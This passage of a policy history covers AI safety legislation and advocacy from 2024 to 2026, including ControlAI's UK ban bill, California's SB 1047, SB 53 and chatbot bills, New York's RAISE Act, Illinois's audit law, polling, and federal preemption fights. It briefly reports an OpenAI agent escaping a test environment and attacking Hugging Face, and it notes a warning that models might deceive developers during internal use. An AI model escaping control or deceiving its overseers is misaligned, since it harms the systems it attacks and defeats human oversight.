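On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would outlaw any system that could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. ControlAI, the group most committed to talking about extinction, thus based its definition on national security. The definition would be hard to apply, since a prosecutor would have to prove what a system could do before it had done it. The bill partly addresses this by letting the government monitor and restrict precursor technologies.

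Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek a treaty during Britain's G20 presidency. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. This one was due for its next debate on November 13. On November 18, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced another debate, led by a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement.

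At the end of November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda, which was close to one of the letter's two requests, but he proposed international guardrails rather than a ban. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and may have influenced him. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to recent conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Events had also changed the debate. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and politicians who had never met ControlAI could read about it in the news.

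### Two chatbot bills in California

In 2025 California legislators passed two bills on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Both bills followed reports and lawsuits alleging that chatbots had helped young people kill themselves or had engaged them in sexual role play. Lima-Strong (2025) covered the contest between the two bills in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

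Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm. She wanted chatbots for children to be "safe by design". Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 covered users of all ages but required less of companies. They would have to tell users they were talking to a machine if the users might otherwise be misled, keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide, and take "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots from steering minors toward sexual conduct.

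Several industry groups opposed both bills at first, but some supported Padilla's as the alternative to AB 1064 after he agreed to weaken it. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had fought SB 1047, called Padilla's bill "practical, targeted, and workable". Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California and the state's pediatricians withdrew their support after the amendments removed outside audits and exempted some video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians warned that the bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Newsom had similarly complained that SB 1047 would create a false sense of security.

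The trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, and two other industry groups reported $100,000 between them. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California together reported about $95,000. The industry groups spent roughly five times as much, but these figures also cover other bills and leave out the summer, when lobbying was probably heaviest.

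Industry ads also appealed to concern for children. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, spent more than $50,000 on over 90 online ads about California politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, saying it would "hurt classrooms" and take tools away from students and teachers.

Bauer-Kahan was optimistic about the governor, who she said was "first and foremost a dad". In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying the vetoed bill's restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using these products at all. Child safety arguments had helped both bills pass the legislature, so they cannot explain why only one became law. The bills differed more in what they required of companies than in the arguments made for them. AB 1064 would have required companies to prove that a chatbot could not foreseeably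 do harm, which is much harder than keeping a protocol, as SB 243 requires. Padilla had also negotiated the final amendments to SB 243 with the governor's office.

### Whether to say "extinction"

Some advocates avoid the word because they expect it to make legislators stop listening. The conservative site RedState dismissed the idea as "AI Doomerism" in *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), which attacked Bernie Sanders's Senate bill to ban superintelligence. But the article also objected to Sanders himself and to ControlAI's advice on the bill, so it is hard to say how much a milder word would have helped. Other critics suspect a sales technique; TechRadar blamed the demand for a kill switch on OpenAI's "fear-based marketing".

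Legislators can also struggle to see what they could do about so large a danger. One British parliamentarian interrupted the ControlAI adviser's explanation to ask what any single member could do, and the adviser has since raised practical steps earlier in each meeting. A former policy worker, commenting on the adviser's post, thought that getting AI onto the agenda at all could be a success, even if a politician said less about the scale or urgency than advocates would like.

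The adviser argues for candor mainly because politicians talk to one another, and an advocate who gives each party a different reason will lose the trust of both. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, likewise writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words". The companies' leaders have also described the danger in grave terms. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. An advocate who leaves out this danger is therefore telling legislators less than the industry has told the public.

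Staying silent about a risk also weakens advocates' position once bargaining begins. A senator who supports a frontier-model bill because she has heard that it protects consumers has little reason to defend its shutdown clause when a trade group asks her to drop it. Whether such silence misleads legislators depends on the bill. Presenting AB 1064 as a child-safety measure misled nobody, because it was one, but a group that supported it mainly to set a precedent for controlling superintelligence would have been hiding its motive.

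Baroness Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, combines the arguments. In an interview with Ahmed (2026) for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she complained that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and wanted more investment in British ones, then said that globally "we face a far more existential risk". Combining them may widen her coalition, but a supporter who cares only about British industry could abandon her when the restrictions affect British companies.

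ControlAI's 125 signatures show that many politicians will sign a statement containing the word, but the group did not try a version without it, so it is unclear whether more would have signed that.

### Three pollsters on SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, pollsters working for supporters and opponents of SB 1047 asked Californians about the bill and got very different results. The American Prospect compared the polls on the day of the Assembly vote. The California Chamber of Commerce, which paid for the opponents' poll, is a separate organization from Chamber of Progress.

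| Who commissioned it | When | How the question described the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a co-sponsor | May | The Prospect gives only the result | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation | July, early August and late August | In the last poll, companies would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | 59%, 65% and 70% support |
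| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | A new agency would determine "how AI models can be developed", small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and some say companies and jobs would leave | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

Support therefore differed by 42 percentage points within a single month. Wiener said the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The question was accurate about the agency, which Wiener removed from the bill three days after the poll ended. But its claim about small start-ups was misleading, since the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

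The AI Policy Institute's question was closer to the bill's text, but its wording also favored the institute's side. It left out what compliance would cost and that the rules covered only the most expensive models. Its reference to liability could also have led respondents to think the bill gave victims a new right to sue, which it did not. A Democratic strategist with no role in the bill told the Prospect that the institute at least tried to present balanced arguments.

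Both questions described the bill to respondents, most of whom probably had no earlier opinion of it. The polls are therefore better evidence that voters like safety tests and dislike fines on start-ups than of what they thought of SB 1047.

### National surveys

Broader polls have found consistent concern about AI. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slowly. About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) but did not give a sample size.

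About 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competition with China. An advocate could reasonably conclude that human control is a popular goal, but the question did not measure what people would give up for it.

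The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents that summer do not seem to have changed opinion much. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had put the figure at 63 percent. The comparison is rough, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

The AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans in July 2023. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86 percent of all respondents said it could accidentally cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). These answers suggest that ordinary voters find the idea of extinction less outlandish than British political aides had feared, although agreeing that something could happen is a weak commitment.

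Supporting a ban is a stronger position. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 percent of the 1,118 Americans surveyed by the institute and YouGov in September 2023 wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Three years later, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use it to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. These results are compatible, since a person can want to stop superintelligence and keep developing other AI. They are less encouraging for a group like Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier work.

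Voters also disagree about who should act. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development of AI. Asked who should oversee it, 28 percent of respondents chose the industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that by May 2026, nearly 8 in 10 called federal regulation extremely or very urgent.

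### What officials think

Surveys of politicians are rarer. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Most of the increase came from Republicans, whose support rose from 43 to 68 percent, while Democrats' rose from 75 to 84 percent.

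The officials mostly feared everyday harms. For example, 83 percent expected more surveillance and 69 percent more misinformation. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most dangers and benefits, but Democrats were more willing to support particular policies. This is a problem for lobbying that relies on describing the danger well, because officials who agree about a danger can still disagree about whether the government should act. The respondents were local officials, and 52 percent of them said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A state senator who has already heard from OpenAI's lobbyist may respond differently.

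### Experiments

An experiment can show what changes people's answers, rather than just what they say in an ordinary poll, because researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a question.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they recruited 14,239 adults through the survey company Dynata, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They set quotas for age, gender and education so that each sample would resemble its country's population. Each imaginary proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

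Putting safety first raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44 percent to 56 percent. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The safety effect was statistically significant in every country except China, where it was in the same direction. Political ideology made no difference.

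Survey respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs prioritized safety less strongly than others did. Many legislators belong to that group, so advocates may find them harder to persuade with safety arguments than surveys of the public suggest.

Lundgren and Tallberg gave everyone a balanced account of the benefits and risks, and varied the design of the rules. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) instead varied which risks or benefits people read about. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the criticism that talk of extinction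 distracts the public from discrimination and other present problems. But participants were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with, so advocates who want to start from what people already fear have reason to campaign about children or consumers. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether a more worried person would support a particular law.

### From opinion to votes

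Even a well-designed poll is little help in predicting how a legislator will vote. Respondents can support safety tests without giving anything up, then choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion. A politician who knows this can safely ignore a 70 percent majority and listen to a smaller group that will remember the vote.

Demand Progress tried to measure this in December 2025 by asking 2,257 likely voters about their own choices. Among Democrats, 61 percent said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws. That result is more useful to a lobbyist than evidence of general concern, but people give an issue more weight when a survey asks about it alone than when they vote.

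Legislators also vote on a specific text after hearing from its opponents. SB 1047 passed both houses easily, as the favorable polls would suggest, but the governor vetoed it. He also vetoed AB 1064, although its cause was popular. In Congress, leaders can keep a popular bill from reaching a vote. To find out whether public opinion affects votes, researchers would have to compare legislators' votes with opinion in their districts, while accounting for party and donations.

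None of these experiments varied only the danger that a real bill was said to address. The SB 1047 polls come closest, but the pollsters used different samples and described different provisions, so nobody can say how much of the 42-point gap came from the framing. A proper test would give everyone the same accurate summary of a bill but introduce it to some people as protection against extinction and to others as protection for children or national security.

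ControlAI could have run a version of this on politicians by randomly leaving the sentence about extinction out of half its statements. With 80 meetings in each group and about half of the politicians signing, the test would reliably have detected only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. ControlAI would also have had to give politicians different messages, which its adviser rejects on principle.

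## 2025 and 2026: state laws on disclosure and audits

In 2025 Senator Wiener and his allies based a new bill, SB 53, on a report by the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a sponsor of SB 53.

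### The working group's report

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the governor's working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it at length in a July analysis of SB 53.

The report compared AI with tobacco, whose makers knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about their models, so the group wanted them to disclose the risks they find and what they do about them. It also recommended a system for reporting incidents, and protection for employees who report a danger even when the company has broken no law. But a developer can disclose only what it knows, so the group considered disclosure insufficient and called assessment by outsiders "essential".

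The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 when amendments in July turned it into a disclosure bill. That month, its official title still mentioned only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. In a letter to the committee, the Secure AI Project matched the bill to four of the report's recommendations, while admitting that the report endorsed no particular legislation. It also said the bill required little of companies beyond what they already did voluntarily. Linking the bill to the report was shrewd, since Newsom had chosen the experts himself and would have found it awkward to veto their advice.

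After the legislature passed SB 53, a wider coalition made a more emotional appeal to the governor. According to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*, the coalition said policymakers had failed to foresee the harms of social media, and that millions of young people were already using the most advanced AI systems. SB 53 concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It does little about the harms parents usually have in mind, and would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to hurt himself.

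Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

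The four main requirements are:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.
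- Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

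CSET calls SB 53 a pared-down version of SB 1047. The biggest cuts were the duty of care and the accompanying ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a company could release a model even if its tests showed that the model could help a novice make a nerve agent, as long as the company published a framework that allowed the release, followed it and reported its test results honestly.

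Developers can also change the frameworks that bind them. A developer can remove one of its own safeguards if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The state cannot forbid the change, though journalists and rivals can criticize it.

SB 53 is easier to enforce than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect. The state can seek a penalty for a missing report or a broken promise even if nobody is hurt, and no judge has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Victims can still sue for negligence under ordinary California law, and evidence that a company ignored its own published framework could help them.

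### What the bill lost between July and September

The bill became stronger at the July hearing, where Wiener agreed to add yearly outside audits. The committee's staff defended the audits by saying that no teacher would let students grade their own exams. The audits would not start until 2030 because the staff accepted that there were too few qualified AI auditors. Wiener also agreed to base penalties on how serious a violation was and whether the company knew about it.

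New amendments had removed the audits and much else from the bill by September 11, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) examined it again. The committee said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | After the July hearing | In September |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
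| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the company's website | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Theft of model weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if it causes death or injury |
| Cyberattacks that count toward catastrophic risk | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
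| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises; legislature decides |

A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the top tier. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any covered model, but would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. A company that expects to earn more than $1 million by releasing a model a week early has no financial reason to wait for its own safety tests, unless it is also worried about bad publicity.

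The changes to the rules on internal use may matter more than the change to the fine. Companies often run their newest models internally before releasing them, and the working group had warned that a capable system might deceive its developers at that stage. Under the July version, anyone could have read a company's assessment of this risk. Now the company sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summary is exempt from California's public records law. As a result, it cannot be checked by outside researchers, who are more likely than an emergency agency to notice a weak test.

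The narrower definitions leave odd gaps. If a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. If a criminal used a model to help shut down a power grid, even $2 billion in damage might not count as a catastrophe under the law, because a human directed the attack. If a model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026, the developer would have to report it only if the escape injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the model deceiving the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

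In July, trade groups objected to the attorney general's power to rewrite the scope of the law and to the words "assist in a cyberattack", and legislators removed both. Legislators seem to have conceded more on whistleblowers than the groups asked for. In their July letter, the groups objected to calling contractors employees but suggested protecting them under another name. The September text left contractors out, so an outside specialist hired to look for dangers in a company's model has no whistleblower protection under SB 53.

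Some changes strengthened the bill. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 casualties to more than 50. Some basic duties, including incident reporting, now also applied to developers with less revenue that had trained a model above the computing threshold.

### Who wanted it and who didn't

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, more warmly than it had SB 1047. The company praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said that leading companies, including itself, already published safety policies, but that competition might push them to disclose less without a law. No other frontier developer appears in the committee's list of supporters.

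Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since the law would place little burden on it and would hold its rivals to practices it already followed. The $100 million revenue threshold that Wiener accepted in July also matched a figure in a proposal Anthropic had published that month. But making voluntary promises binding is useful even if a company supports the law for selfish reasons.

Other companies mostly left it to their trade associations to oppose the bill. Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's "arbitrary" $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the July text had no such threshold. SB 1047 had one, so the group may have reused an old argument.

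The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, mainly because it regulated large companies instead of dangerous models. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. They also quoted Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 and his working group's report, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. SB 53 did depart from the report on this point. Its sponsors had a political reason to do so, since opponents had said SB 1047 would crush start-ups, and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million made that charge harder to repeat.

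The same groups said that publishing a company's cybersecurity practices was almost like a bank posting its camera locations online. The bill let companies black out details that would endanger their security, which addresses most of this concern. Even after the September amendments, the groups called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for 60 days to fix mistakes.

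### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Encode was among the groups that campaigned for it. They presented it as a way to make companies keep the safety promises they had already made.

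The version that both houses passed was stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule similar to the central provision of SB 1047.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. She kept the 72-hour deadline, dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the amended act and continued to ask for a federal law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

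Sources disagree about whether New York's final law requires audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says that New York kept a single audit, due when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The California committee's July analysis also described audits in the New York bill, but its September comparison did not mention them. The NYU account seems more likely to be right, because several law firms describe Illinois as the first state to require any outside audit of frontier developers.

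### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, revived the idea that California had abandoned. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored it. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

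The Illinois act has the same thresholds as SB 53 (10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue) and requires the same kinds of documents. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied, and the developer must publish a redacted summary, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

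The Secure AI Project was again one of the bill's main advocates. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies "grade their own homework". California's committee staff had made much the same comparison a year earlier. Pritzker and Edly-Allen blamed Congress for failing to act.

Didech cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a city's water utility as evidence that the dangers were real. The act might not cover either. It deals with mass casualties and major damage that a model helps to cause through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escaping control. A shooter who took encouragement from a chatbot does not clearly fit any of these, nor does a person who used AI as a tool to attack a water system.

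OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told a Senate committee that the company was open to a coordinated approach led by the states, though it thought the federal government was well placed to lead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told WIRED that the company was now working to get a series of similar state laws passed.

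TechNet still criticized the audits, saying they would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without clear rules. In response to related concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the emergency agency, legislators amended the bill to clarify who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors should protect company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the act gives private citizens no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation.

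TechNet was right that the profession is immature. California's committee had wanted to give auditors more than four years to prepare, but Illinois gave them about 18 months. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how developers often choose and pay their outside evaluators, limit what those evaluators can see of a model, and give them very little time. Under SB 315, the developer also hires its own auditor, who may worry about losing next year's contract.

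Even an honest and competent auditor can only catch a developer that breaks its own framework, for example by skipping a biological weapons test it promised to run. A developer whose framework sets the danger threshold too high would still pass the audit.

The table sets the three laws beside the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
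|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | Probably none | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
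| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | Partly in 2027, mostly in 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them an emerging patchwork. The first description is probably closer for a developer, which can write one framework that satisfies every state and use the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, so few large developers could afford to avoid them.

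### Enforcement so far

Only California's law was in force in 2026. In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). His office needed them to read companies' frameworks and check whether each company had followed its own.

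No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 has become widely known. This could mean that developers are complying, or that nobody has checked closely. Outsiders can compare a developer's published framework with its transparency report, but incident reports, whistleblower complaints and assessments of internal use are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish their first yearly summaries by January 1, 2027, which will not name the companies.

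### Does disclosure lead to stronger rules?

Many advocates accepted SB 53 as a first step. Disclosure gives legislators evidence they lacked in 2024 and gives auditors material to check. Illinois is the best example of a state building on SB 53. Nine months after Newsom signed it, Illinois adopted California's framework requirement and added an outside check. Virginia ordered a study of independent evaluation in April 2026, and Connecticut started a pilot program in May. In September, California passed SB 813, which sets up state approval for outside evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

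The opposite worry is that a weak law takes the place of a strong one. Legislators who have passed an AI safety act can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that new rules are premature until the existing ones have had time to work. SB 1047 is poor evidence for this, because Newsom vetoed it before anyone wrote the disclosure bill. New York is much better evidence, because both houses had approved a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The ban needed only the governor's signature, but she replaced it with something close to SB 53. California's law gave her a ready-made alternative that large companies could accept, although she might have vetoed the act without it.

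OpenAI's change of position is evidence for the same conclusion. It opposed a bill with a duty of care and then supported one without it. If the company thought disclosure laws would soon lead to a duty of care, it would have had good reason to oppose them too. It may also have wanted consistent rules across the states, or expected Congress to act before the states went further.

Disclosure laws have so far led to more checking of what companies say, but they have not limited the risks companies may take. None of the three states has restored the duty of care. The states have had little time, and California has barely begun to collect the evidence that might persuade legislators to go further. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on which developers SB 53 should cover are also due by January 1, 2027, but the department can advise only on who must disclose. Requiring developers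 to make their models safer would take a new law.

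## 2025 and 2026: company money and the campaign to override state laws

While states were passing disclosure laws, much of the AI industry asked Congress to block those laws. Congress considered the idea twice in 2025 and dropped it both times. Investors also began spending heavily on elections, and a rival network with money from Anthropic spent heavily to oppose them.

OpenAI thought only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supported state laws such as California's and New York's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

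### The arguments for overriding the states

The most common complaint is about a "patchwork" of state laws that would make companies follow different rules in every state. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted in 38 states in 2025, but most dealt with subjects such as deepfakes or state agencies' own use of AI, and required nothing of a company training a frontier model. When the Senate voted on the issue in July 2025, no state had a frontier safety law in force. Three states have since passed one, but a single safety framework can satisfy all three.

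The complaint is stronger for companies that use AI to make decisions about people. After the November 2026 elections, the National Law Review told businesses to prepare for separate California and Colorado rules on automated decisions, both starting January 1, 2027. An employer that screens job applicants in both states has to check two laws. That is a reason to coordinate rules on hiring software, but not to cancel frontier safety laws.

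The second argument is competition with China. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the billionaires who fund the industry's political groups say they are trying to keep the United States from losing the AI race. The existing state laws are unlikely to decide that race, because they mostly require documents that leading developers were already publishing, and the fines are small. China also regulates its own companies, which must pass a security assessment before they can offer many chatbots to the public, largely so that the government can control political content. The argument would be stronger against a law that could delay a release, as SB 1047 could have. It also has some merit against the revenue thresholds in the state laws, as trade groups pointed out when they cited DeepSeek in opposing SB 53.

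The third argument, that state laws burden small firms, is weak against the frontier laws because their revenue thresholds exempt small developers from most of the duties. It applies better to laws like SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, which has no such threshold.

### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Republican leaders chose a budget bill because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding.

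The moratorium was so broad that it united groups and officials who rarely worked together. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it because it would block frontier safety laws. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it, as did 17 Republican governors, who objected to the federal government taking power from the states.

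Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on both subjects. Other opponents said the exemptions would not work, and she abandoned the deal. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium also voted to delete it once they knew they had lost, so the count overstates the opposition.

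The Brennan Center (2025) reported that by October the moratorium's backers were planning a new version. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding one to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and few members want to vote against. President Trump publicly urged them to do it. Attorneys general wrote to Congress again, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also objected. In December, the leaders left the moratorium out of the bill.

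### The executive order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, and a court needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with a federal statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026. The order did not stop the two states closest to acting, although it may have discouraged others.

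The order also required White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress, which they published in March 2026 as a framework for a national law. The framework would have let states keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their control over where companies build data centers, and their rules for their own use of AI. But it would have barred states from regulating AI development or penalizing a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its model.

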